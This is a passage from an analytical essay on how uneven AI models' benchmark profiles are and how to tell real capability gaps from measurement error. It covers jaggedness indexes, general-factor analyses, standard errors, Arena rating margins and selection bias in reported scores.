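This is the scatter of the clipped profile divided by $\sqrt{N}$. It is zero if the model is equally far above or below people on every test, and it can't exceed $C$.

The worked example uses the AIME, a 15-question maths exam for strong school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Humans average 6.24 out of 15 on the AIME, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, with a standard deviation of 22.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 13.20 on the AIME, so its standard score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. It got 41% on ARC-AGI-1, which gives (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02. The standard deviation of the model's two standard scores is half the difference between them, or 1.50.

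| | AIME | ARC-AGI-1 | Mean | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tests, but far more on the puzzles, so its index is lower. Morris and colleagues interpret this as the model's performance becoming more even.

The numbers are meant to illustrate the method, not to endorse the two benchmarks. Two tests are too few to describe a model, and a single unusual test can dominate even a longer list. Model E's five standard scores relative to people give an index of 2.2, which drops to 0.55 without clock reading.

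The choice of human group matters as much. Morris and colleagues describe the AIME group as experts, but they don't describe the people who did the puzzles that way. If ordinary adults averaged 1 on the AIME with a standard deviation of 1.5 (invented figures), Gemini 2.5 Pro would be about 8 standard deviations above them. Clipping would cut that to 3, and the model's index would be 2.01 instead of 1.50.

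In that case the clipping point would largely determine the result. Morris and colleagues suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99th, which is about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. That would lower the index from 2.01 to 1.66. With no clipping, the index would be about 4.6. Clipping also hides progress, because improvement past the limit on a test isn't counted.

Even a model with full marks on both tests would have an index of 0.47, because it would be 2.50 standard deviations above people on the AIME but only 1.57 above them on ARC-AGI-1. Since it couldn't score any higher on ARC-AGI-1, it could become perfectly smooth only by scoring lower on the AIME.

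### Whether the gaps mean anything

Standard scores, residuals and the jaggedness index all treat the size of a gap as meaningful. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. One degree Celsius is the same step in temperature anywhere on the scale. But if one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, nobody would say that the first is 50% better at maths.

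Lewis separates two steps in getting from a score to a claim about ability. The score has to reflect what the test measures, and what the test measures has to reflect what the reader cares about. If both connections are at least loose, the higher scorer is probably the better one, but concluding anything about how much better requires both to be almost exact. For example, perhaps only the last fraction of a per cent of reliability counts for an autopilot, while any success rate above zero might be transformative for scientific breakthroughs.

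Converting the scores to another scale doesn't remove the difficulty. A standard score divides by the spread of whichever group took the test, which doesn't make the steps equal. A given Elo gap always corresponds to the same odds of winning, but the odds between two entries depend on how finely the judges can tell them apart. Lewis imagines two workers, one 10% more productive than the other. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always pick the better worker, while one who notices only differences of 50% will pick almost at random. The same 10% difference in productivity therefore produces a huge "Elo gap" with the first employer and a small one with the second.

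Epoch AI, however, describes its own index, the ECI, as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that those intervals depend on the curve Epoch chose for turning scores into capability. On the logistic curve, going from 96% to 97% takes about seven times as much extra capability as going from 50% to 51%, whereas on a straight line both steps take the same amount. Lewis points out that both shapes fitted the data about equally well when Ho and colleagues tried them, so the benchmark results can't show which gaps are larger.

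Lewis makes a similar case against time horizons, which the research organisation METR uses to measure progress. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability rose in proportion to the horizon, that one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis reasonably considers that conclusion absurd.

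He mainly objects to claims about the speed of AI progress, but his objection also applies to profiles. It doesn't affect the order of models on a single test, their ranks and percentiles, or the finding that Gemini went from below the human average on ARC-AGI-1 to above it. Stretching either scale would still leave Model E third on clock reading and 21st on school maths. A score can also count something useful in itself. If a firm's work closely resembles a benchmark's tasks, completing ten more in every hundred benefits the firm, whatever that implies about capability.

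Gaps can probably also be compared when they differ greatly in size. Lewis accepts that people can rank some gaps without having a unit for them. For example, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. He adds that ranking becomes difficult when there are many small gaps of similar size. Mistral Large 4 is 54 points behind the best score in science and 21 points behind in knowledge work, so its shortfall in science is plausibly bigger. Its gaps of 36 points in coding and 32 in the general category are too similar to rank this way. The model's scores of 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science also don't mean that it is three times as good at knowledge work.

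Small differences between standard scores also fail, as do small residuals, because another equally good curve could change their order. The jaggedness index is even more vulnerable because it combines gaps from different tests into one number. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, marks lost on the AIME fell from 1.8 to 0.75, and the share of puzzles failed on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 59% to 25%. Both fell by a factor of about 2.4, so measured by the reduction in errors, the model improved equally on the two tests and became no less jagged.

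*AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests comparing sample outputs from two models side by side to judge how much better one is than the other.

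## How uneven a leading model's results should be expected to be

A model that is well ahead of other frontier models overall will probably still score below their average on two or three benchmarks out of twenty. That estimate depends on how strongly results on different benchmarks correlate and on which models are compared.

### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 over all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category (maths, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (Epoch AI's notes on method swap the last two figures, presumably by mistake.) If abilities follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that two benchmarks agree about three times in four on which of two randomly chosen models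 is better.

Some pairs of benchmarks may have had as few as five models in common, so the medians are more reliable than the correlation for any one pair. The median correlation between a benchmark and the ECI, Epoch AI's overall index, was 0.90, but the lowest was 0.46. Epoch AI computes the index from these same benchmarks, so high correlations are expected and the 0.46 is more notable. A model's overall standing is a fairly weak predictor of its score on the benchmark with that correlation.

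People's test scores show the same kind of agreement. Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain it (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). The general factor for a set of tests is the statistical dimension that accounts for the largest share of the differences between test-takers. In people, it typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores.

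In language models it usually accounts for more. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, looked for hidden dimensions behind Artificial Analysis' scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Only one dimension was larger than random numbers would produce, and it accounted for 75% of the variation.

That percentage is an average over the ten tests. A benchmark's loading measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly its results follow the general factor. The square of the loading is the share of the benchmark's variation that the factor accounts for. GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, had the highest loading at 0.94, so the factor accounts for 89% of its variation. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard exam questions, had the lowest at 0.77, which gives 59%. An unexpected result is therefore much more likely on Humanity's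 Last Exam than on GPQA Diamond.

Other sets of models and tests give similar figures. Krakauer reports that in 2024 Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They thought "achievement" was a better name than "intelligence" for what the benchmarks measured. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for a recent set of frontier models. These percentages come from different methods, so a ten-point difference between them may not be meaningful.

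### Old models, new models and big models

All of these figures depend on which models are in the sample. Height and vocabulary are closely correlated among children aged four to sixteen, because older children are taller and know more words, but they are hardly correlated within one school class. A sample of models from 2019 to 2025 is like the wider group of children. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* gives this range of release dates as a reason for some of the high correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. One of the benchmarks in the comparison, METR's time horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL to Claude Opus 4.5.

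Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time. He collected published scores for 19 models on five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. This sum, called the first component, captured 90% of the variation. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model was above or below the line for its release date. The first component of these differences still captured 77% of their variation. Models that were above the line on one benchmark were mostly above it on the others, so the general factor isn't just a result of newer models being better.

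Model size could also explain why scores on different tasks tend to rise together. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of questions from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, which range from sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between sets was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average fell to 0.48. Larger models do better on most tasks, but some models also tend to do better than others of the same size across different tasks.

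Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor in such studies is mainly a stand-in for size. In his simplest analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. In the version he prefers, which accounts for size and also puts the scores on a logistic scale, two factors of 41% and 36% replaced it. But a version with the logistic scale and no information about size gave nearly the same result, 41% and 37%. The change of scale, rather than the information about size, therefore seems to have split the factor. The number of abilities that this kind of analysis finds depends partly on how the scores are scaled.

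The general factor may also have weakened. Krakauer grouped models by period and analysed four benchmarks (the same five without GPQA Diamond) within each period.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

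He connects the drop to models that reason at length before they answer, which pulled ahead on hard mathematics without gaining as much elsewhere. He also warns that four models are too few to confirm this. Such a small sample can't show much, since four models with random scores on four unrelated tests would give a first component of roughly 60%. The fall from 92% to 80% is based on more models, but still only eight in one group and seven in the other. It could also occur without any change in how models specialise, if the later group had a smaller range of ability or if scores bunched near full marks.

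### What the general factor leaves over

A model's strengths and weaknesses appear in the residuals, the differences between its real scores and the scores that the ECI's method predicts. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues found that the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Some of the misses weren't random. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two developers have focused on different things.

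Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* searched more systematically, applying principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component was again the general factor: it captured about half the variation, and every benchmark listed for it had a positive weight.

The next component gave positive weights to agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, for example to operate a computer or do office work. It gave negative weights to tests of video understanding and physical reasoning from images, and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A colleague of the post's writer recognised this pattern as Claude's. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest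 were all from OpenAI. Those five OpenAI models included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component reflects something other than general ability.

The evidence for "Claudiness" is mixed. The component was only just larger than random data would produce, and many of the scores behind it were estimates, because few models had scores on every test. Epoch AI filled each gap using the scores of the five most similar models. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, this method will copy the family's pattern of scores into the gaps and make the family look more distinctive than it is. On the other hand, the component matches both what Anthropic was known to be working on and the residuals that Ho and colleagues found with a different method, though on much of the same data.

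The leaders on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index fit the pattern only loosely, because Claude models came first on business projects and real software, but also on very hard exam questions.

After removing the general factor from his five benchmarks, Krakauer found that MATH and GPQA Diamond were still positively correlated (0.59), as were GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond were negatively correlated (−0.80). He interprets the two positive pairs as hard reasoning and routine execution. Arithmetic explains why most of the leftover correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, though Krakauer treats this as a finding. If five tests have nearly equal loadings on the general factor, a model's five leftover scores must add up to about zero. Positive leftovers on some tests must then be offset by negative ones on others, and the correlations between them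 must average about −0.25. The pairs that stay positive despite this are more informative.

The curve behind the ECI can also be fitted with several abilities per model instead of one. A Bayesian version with four, fitted in the summer of 2026, has separate scales for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-and-answer tests. It predicted held-out scores far better than a version with one ability. Some of that improvement probably comes from including people as test-takers, since people find many abstract puzzles easy and graduate science questions hard, while the reverse is true of many models. The fit also used only about 6% of the possible scores. Repeated runs produced different sets of four abilities until its builders added assumptions, such as that each release in a family is probably better than the one before.

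Language models could have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged, although the *ADELE technical blog* argues that nobody can consistently accept both claims. A general factor that accounts for 75% of the variation on a test leaves 25% unexplained, so a model's score on each test will typically be about half a standard deviation above or below what the factor predicts. That is enough to make any profile look uneven. The factor also describes differences between models, so it has no bearing on jaggedness in the strict sense, which compares models with people. The blog's other objection, that the choice of benchmarks affects the result, is harder to answer. The benchmarks in these studies cover a small part of what anyone might ask a model to do and include a lot of mathematics and reasoning, and similar tests will always seem to share a factor.

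### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general factor. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that one ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities, so developers work on them all at once.

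Psychologists have had the same argument about people for a century. Krakauer describes an alternative to Spearman's theory that Thomson proposed in 1916, in which each test draws on a sample of many small abilities. Any two tests share some of these abilities by chance, so their scores correlate without any single cause. Later theorists suggested that separate abilities might help each other develop. Correlations alone can't settle the argument for either people or AI models.

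Past AI systems have varied in how broad their abilities were. AlphaGo could beat any human at go but could do nothing else. Language models trained on ordinary web text overtook specialised systems at a range of language tasks without being trained separately for each one.

Krakauer's and Kearns' results rule out the explanation that models look generally good only because they are newer or bigger, but differences in developers' resources could also make them look that way. A developer with more money, better data and more staff than its rivals can improve its models in ten unrelated areas, making them better than others of the same date and size in all ten.

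"Claudiness" is a small piece of evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models became excellent at that without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries to be stronger evidence. If one ability governed everything, most of that money would be wasted. But this doesn't decide the question either, since developers might buy specialised data because training on it also improves a model at other things.

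*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared scores for coding (SWE-bench) and science (GPQA Diamond) for 34 models from ten developers between 2024 and 2026. The two scores had a correlation of 0.72, but the slope of the relationship varied fivefold between developers. That would be odd if both scores depended on a single ability. However, there were only three or four models per developer on average, so some of the slopes must be very uncertain.

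A better test would be to invent a benchmark for something unusual, which no developer had trained for, and see whether scores on it follow the general factor. (Outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data.) Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this when they gave ten models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use on people: completing patterns of shapes, searching boxes for hidden tokens without checking the same box twice, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The models' combined scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their averages on eleven standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation would predict.

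The patterns of shapes, presented as images, were an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open-weights model, solved about 49% of them and GPT-5 about 28%, while people average 81%. On the easier setting of another image test, which involves searching for tokens in boxes, GPT-5 scored 0.93 out of 1 and Qwen 0.03. The ranking of two models can therefore reverse from one image test to another. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.09 correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. The shape puzzles could therefore be unrelated to the general factor, or they could correlate with it about as strongly as benchmarks from different categories typically correlate with each other.

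The evidence best fits a mixture in which gains carry over between many tasks, but some abilities improve only if a developer works on them. The more the general factor depends on what developers choose to work on, the more often a strong model's low score will reflect something its developer hasn't worked on, and the easier that weakness should be to fix in the next version.

### How often a leader falls below average

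The correlations make it possible to estimate how many poor results a leading model should have. Let $g$ be a model's general ability and $e_j$ its residual on test $j$, both measured in standard deviations. If every pair of tests has the correlation $r$, the model's standard score on test $j$ is

$$x_j=\sqrt{r}\,g+\sqrt{1-r}\,e_j$$

This assumes that all the tests follow a single general factor equally closely and that the residuals are independent and normally distributed. It also treats Epoch AI's rank correlation of 0.68 as an ordinary correlation, which makes little difference because the equivalent ordinary correlation would be 0.70.

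With $r=0.68$, the formula becomes $x_j=0.82g+0.57e_j$. A model whose general ability is 1.5 standard deviations above average is ahead of about 93% of models. On a typical test it should score 1.24 standard deviations above average. It scores below average only if its residual is below −1.24 / 0.57 = −2.19, which has a 1.4% chance. The chance that it scores below average on at least one of twenty tests is $1-0.9856^{20}$, or about 25%.

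So three times out of four, a model that good would be above average on everything. But "average" here means the average of a group that includes old and small models, and hardly anyone compares a new frontier model with those. Suppose instead that the group contains only frontier models, and that their general ability is half as spread out. Statisticians call this range restriction. The variance due to general ability falls to a quarter of what it was, from 0.68 to 0.17. The variance of the residuals stays at 0.32, assuming that frontier models have strengths and weaknesses as large as anyone else's. The correlation between two tests is now

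$$\frac{0.17}{0.17+0.32}\approx 0.35$$

The correlation has halved only because the models are closer together in general ability. The tests are the same, and the models are no more specialised than before.

A model 1.5 standard deviations above the frontier average in general ability is about as far ahead as the best of ten models would typically be. Its general ability gives it a lead of 0.62 on a typical test, not much more than the 0.57 that a residual of one standard deviation can take away. It falls below the frontier average on 14% of tests and has about a 95% chance of doing so on at least one of twenty.

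| Spread of general ability, relative to all models | Correlation between tests | Leader below average on a given test | Leader below average on at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.68 | 1.4% | 25% |
| Three quarters | 0.54 | 5% | 65% |
| Half | 0.35 | 14% | 95% |
| A third | 0.19 | 23% | over 99% |

The figure of one half is an assumption, and it is probably too generous for the very best models. Ho and colleagues put their ten most capable models within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, while the better-known models in their data, from Claude 2.0 to GPT-5, covered 1.25 units. Among models that close together, ranking first overall makes a bad result on any one test only slightly less likely.

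The half-spread case also suggests how uneven a whole profile should be. Over twenty tests, the best and worst results of any frontier model in the group, leading or not, should be about three standard deviations apart. On its worst test, the leader should typically beat only about a quarter of the group, which would place it seventh or eighth out of ten. A table that shows a new model at the top of nineteen benchmarks, like the one Google published with Gemini 3, may therefore reflect the choice of benchmarks as well as the strength of the model.

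With nine benchmarks instead of twenty, the leader has about a 73% chance of at least one below-average result. Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index overall but placed behind at least four other models on AA-Briefcase, which is unsurprising for a leading model.

Real benchmarks break the assumptions in several ways. For one, some follow the general factor more closely than others. A model 1.5 standard deviations above the average of all models would have a 22% chance of scoring below average on the benchmark whose correlation with the ECI is only 0.46, compared with about 0.1% on a benchmark with a correlation of 0.90. A few benchmarks that are only loosely related to the general factor can therefore account for most of a leading model's poor results.

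The residuals aren't independent either. A model that reads images badly will tend to do worse than expected on every test that uses images. As an extreme case, suppose the twenty tests fall into five groups of four, and a model always has the same residual on all four tests in a group. The chance that the leader has any below-average result drops from 95% to 52%, but each weakness then shows up on four tests. The average number of below-average results stays at 2.7 out of twenty.

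The residuals here also include plain measurement error, so some of these poor results would disappear if someone ran the tests again.

### Last place

Coming last is much rarer for a leader than coming below average. Suppose that the leader takes a test alongside nine other models picked at random from the frontier group, with general ability again half as spread out as among all models. To come last, it needs a very bad residual, and all nine of the others have to stay ahead of it. The chance is about 0.8% on any one test. On at least one of twenty tests, it is about 14%. (If none of the other nine is better overall, the figure is closer to 12%.)

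On a test unrelated to the general factor, the leader is as likely to come last as any of the other nine models. Its chance is 10%, about twelve times as high as on an ordinary test.

The number that applies depends on how the reader found the result. If a company chose one test in advance and the leading model comes last on it, the 0.8% applies, and bad luck is a poor explanation. The 14% applies if someone looks through twenty results and picks out the worst, because about one leader in seven would come last on at least one test even if nothing were unusual about the model or the tests.

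Even then, the last place is more likely to be on an unusual test than the number of such tests would suggest. Suppose two of the twenty tests are unrelated to the general factor and the other eighteen are ordinary. The leader should average 0.20 last places on the two unrelated tests and 0.14 on the other eighteen combined, so nearly three in five of its last places would come from a tenth of the tests.

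A specialised model can produce the same result even on a test that follows the general factor for other models. The calculation uses the same typical residual size for every model, but a model whose developer left out a skill, such as reading images, may score several standard deviations below expectation on any test that needs it. Its results on similar tests should then be low too.

Even rare testing faults matter here. If one result in a hundred were wrong badly enough to put any model last, for example because the harness failed to pass on the model's answers, such faults would cause more than half of a leading model's last places on ordinary tests. The same fault in a weak model's results would attract less attention, because people expect a weak model to be at the bottom.

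## Telling a real gap from measurement error

A model that solves 20 of the 40 physics problems in CritPt's hard subset scores 50%. On 40 other problems of the same kind and difficulty, it could easily score 42% or 58% without being any better or worse at physics. The standard error gives the typical size of such a miss. For a test that marks each task pass or fail, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

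where $p$ is the share of tasks the model solves and $n$ is the number of tasks. At a score of 50%, it comes to 7.9 points for CritPt's 40 problems, 6.2 for the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 0.9 for the 3,000 questions of AA-Omniscience. About two scores in three fall within one standard error of the model's true level, meaning its average over an endless supply of such tasks, and about 95% fall within two. A CritPt score of 50% is therefore compatible with a true level anywhere from about 34% to 66%.

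The formula assumes that every task is drawn independently from that supply, which is rarely quite true. The 91 tasks in AA-Briefcase come from only four business projects, and tasks within a project share files and background. If a model's results on two tasks from the same project had a correlation of 0.1, the 91 tasks would measure its performance only about as precisely as 29 unrelated tasks.

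### Running the same tasks again

Artificial Analysis runs each of the 40 CritPt problems five times and averages the 200 attempts, but this gives a less precise score than 200 different problems would. A model might always solve a third of the problems, never solve another third, and solve the rest half the time. Only its results on the last group would vary between runs. Endless repeats would remove that variation, but the score would still depend on how many problems of each kind were among the 40.

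With $k$ runs of each task, the error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\omega^2}{k}\right)}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance across tasks in the model's chance of success (0.167 in the example), and $\omega^2$ is the average variance between runs of the same task (0.083). Repeated runs shrink only the second term. On CritPt, five runs cut the error from 7.9 points to 6.8, and a thousand runs would cut it only to about 6.5.

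The table applies the example to six benchmarks, using the number of runs that Artificial Analysis gives each. The last column covers only the noise between runs, so it shows how far the score would typically move if someone repeated the whole test on the same tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs of each | Error with one run | Error with all runs | Noise between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt, hard subset | 40 | 5 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 2.0 |
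| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 3 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| AA-Omniscience (accuracy) | 3,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

An error of 2 points for CritPt may well be right for the noise between runs, but the error is about 7 points if the score is used to make a claim about research-level physics in general.

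The same calculation gives a rough estimate for the whole Artificial Analysis index, excluding AA-Briefcase, whose Elo rating has no such simple formula. If the other components behaved like the example, repeating all the tests would typically move a model's overall score by about half a point and the difference between two models by about 0.7 points. Gemini 4 Carbon's one-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 in October was about one and a half times that 0.7, too little to rule out luck. With different tasks of the same kind, each model's score would typically move by about 1.3 points.

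### Comparing two models task by task

Suppose one model solves 37 of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 (56%) and another solves 29 (44%), with one run each. If the two scores are treated as independent measurements, the 12-point difference has a standard error of 8.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

But both models attempted the same tasks, and some of those tasks are hard for any model. Suppose both models solved the same 27 tasks and failed the same 27 others. Those 54 tasks don't show which model is better. Of the remaining 12, the first model solved 10 and the second solved the other 2. A fair coin tossed 12 times gives a split at least that lopsided only about 4% of the time. Comparing the models task by task brings the standard error of the difference down to 5.0 points.

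The gain depends on how often the two models succeed and fail on the same tasks. If their successes were unrelated, the split would be more like 21 tasks to 13, and 34 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven nearly a quarter of the time. Published tables rarely allow this comparison, because they give totals rather than results for each task.

Sometimes the totals don't cover the same tasks. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had dropped nine on which a fallback model had taken over. If we treat the scores as two separate measurements, the standard error of their difference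 could be as high as 6.5 points, though it is probably lower because the test gives partial credit. The nine extra tasks could also affect the gap. If Astra averaged 80% on them and 50% on the rest, they would add 2.2 points to its score. Comparing the models on the 113 tasks they share would be fairer and more precise.

### From errors to ranks

Arena, the voting site, prints a ± margin beside each rating, which its help page calls the confidence interval. The company, then called LMArena, published its leaderboard code with an example that computes 95% intervals. LLM Reference, a site that collects scores, lists one of the October ratings as 1495.6, with a 95% interval from 1490.2 to 1500.9. The margin is therefore half the width of a 95% interval, or about two standard errors.

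Newer models have wider margins of error because they have fewer votes. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, its method also gives extra weight to comparisons involving rarely seen models, which makes the ranking fairer but widens the margins of error further.

The table that IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site, published on 23 November begins like this.

| Rank | Model | Rating | Votes |
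|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ±10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ±5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ±9 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ±6 | 16,158 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 ±6 | 18,286 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ±4 | 45,315 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 ±9 | 5,216 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ±3 | 84,188 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1503 ±5 | 22,408 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ±4 | 64,074 |

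Claude Fable 5.2, which led the Artificial Analysis index that month, is seventh here, 2 points ahead of tenth place. The margin of error for the difference between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. (This treats the two errors as independent, which isn't quite right because the ratings are calculated together.) Against Carbon, the margin for the difference is $\sqrt{10^2+9^2}\approx 13$ points and the gap is 24, so Fable 5.2 really is behind. Against Neon in third place, the margin is again 13 but the gap is only 10, so we can't tell from the votes which of the two is better.

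Even the clear gap is small. A lead of 24 points means that voters should prefer Carbon's answer about 53 times in 100.

Arena also publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks a model could hold, given all the models' intervals. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Fable 5.2's interval runs from 1494 to 1512, and only Carbon's and Argon's lie entirely above that, so its best rank is third. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above 1494, which is roughly 20th going by the intervals on Arena's mid-month list. The spreads get much wider further down the list, where the ratings bunch together. The model in 24th place on the mid-month list had a rating of 1485 ±10 and could have been anywhere from 9th to 50th.

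A model's rank can also change when its score barely does. Arena (2026) listed Fable 5.2 eighth with a score of 1502 on 22 November, instead of seventh with 1503.

Statisticians have worked on this problem for schools and hospitals. In *League Tables and Their Limitations* (1996), Goldstein and Spiegelhalter argued that published rankings need intervals around the ranks, and that these intervals are often so wide that few institutions can be told apart. In *Inference for Ranks* (2024), Mogstad, Romano and colleagues developed intervals that allow for the number of comparisons behind each rank. With these intervals, findings about which countries did best and worst on international school tests mostly held up, but several well-known findings about which American neighbourhoods offer children the best chances of moving up did not.

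The number of comparisons can change a model's best possible rank. If each gap gets its own 95% test, Muse Wonder is behind both Carbon (16 points, with a margin of 12) and Argon (9 points, with a margin of 8), so it can rank no higher than third. But each test has a 5% chance of finding a gap where none exists, and Muse has nine rivals in the top ten alone. Adjusting for nine comparisons raises the margins to 16.5 and 11, which are larger than the gaps, so Muse could be first. Arena's simpler rule gives the same result because Muse's interval just touches Carbon's and overlaps Argon's.

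Composite indexes have wide intervals too. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 on its capabilities index, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all score between 161.0 and 161.8, well inside that interval. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so the uncertainty on either side of Fable 5's score equals nearly three months of progress.

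### The lowest of twenty results

People usually look for a model's weakness by picking the lowest of all its results, but measurement error alone can make that result look bad.

A model whose true level is 60 on each of twenty tests will still get different scores if each test has a standard error of 6 points. On average, the lowest of the twenty scores will be 1.87 standard errors, or about 11 points, below the true level, and the highest will be about 11 points above it. A reader would typically see a worst result of 49 and a best of 71, a gap of 22 points, even though the model has no real strengths or weaknesses.

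A result on a test chosen in advance has to be about 12 points from the expected score to fall outside the usual 95% range. The equivalent threshold for the most extreme of twenty results is about 18 points.

Models are better at some things than others, so an extreme score usually reflects both a real difference and measurement error. If a model's true levels vary around its average with a standard deviation of 8 points, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 6, real differences make up 8² / (8² + 6²) = 64% of the variance in its scores. If the model scored 20 points below its average on one test, the best guess is that its true level there is 64% of that, or about 13 points, below average. That gap is still worth investigating, but the model should score about 7 points higher on a fresh set of tasks.

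This is regression to the mean, and it can easily be mistaken for progress. A developer who finds the worst result, changes the training and tests again on new tasks should expect to regain those 7 points even if the change did nothing. Testing again on the same tasks would regain less, because any bad luck in the choice of tasks would remain. A fair comparison would run the old model on the new tasks too.

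High scores fall back for the same reason. Gemini 4 Neon was rated 1518 when it was new on Arena (2026)'s list of 18 November and 1512 four days later, though Arena also changed its label for the model's effort setting. On the separate leaderboard for web front-ends, the first-placed Claude Fable 5.2 fell 14 points in a week to 1824 ±16, according to IT之家. Two cases aren't proof, but both drops are about the size one would expect when a new model's first few thousand votes happen to favor it.

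### The best of several settings

Developers often choose which of a model's scores to publish. If they run a model at four effort settings and report the best score, that score will tend to be too high. When the four settings are equally good, it is too high by about one standard error on average. This standard error includes only the noise between runs, because all four settings use the same tasks. In the Terminal-Bench 4.0 example above, the best score would be about 2 points too high.

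Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured a stronger form of this effect in *The Capability Frontier*. They ran 21 models ten times on each question of 16 benchmarks, then estimated the accuracy a user would get by always picking the best model for each question. Using the highest ten-run average on each question as the best model's ability inflated accuracy by up to 8.7%, because the model with that average had often got lucky on that question. Economists have known about this problem since a 1971 study of auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the prize most.

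If the candidates are really equal, Fowler and colleagues put the expected bias at about

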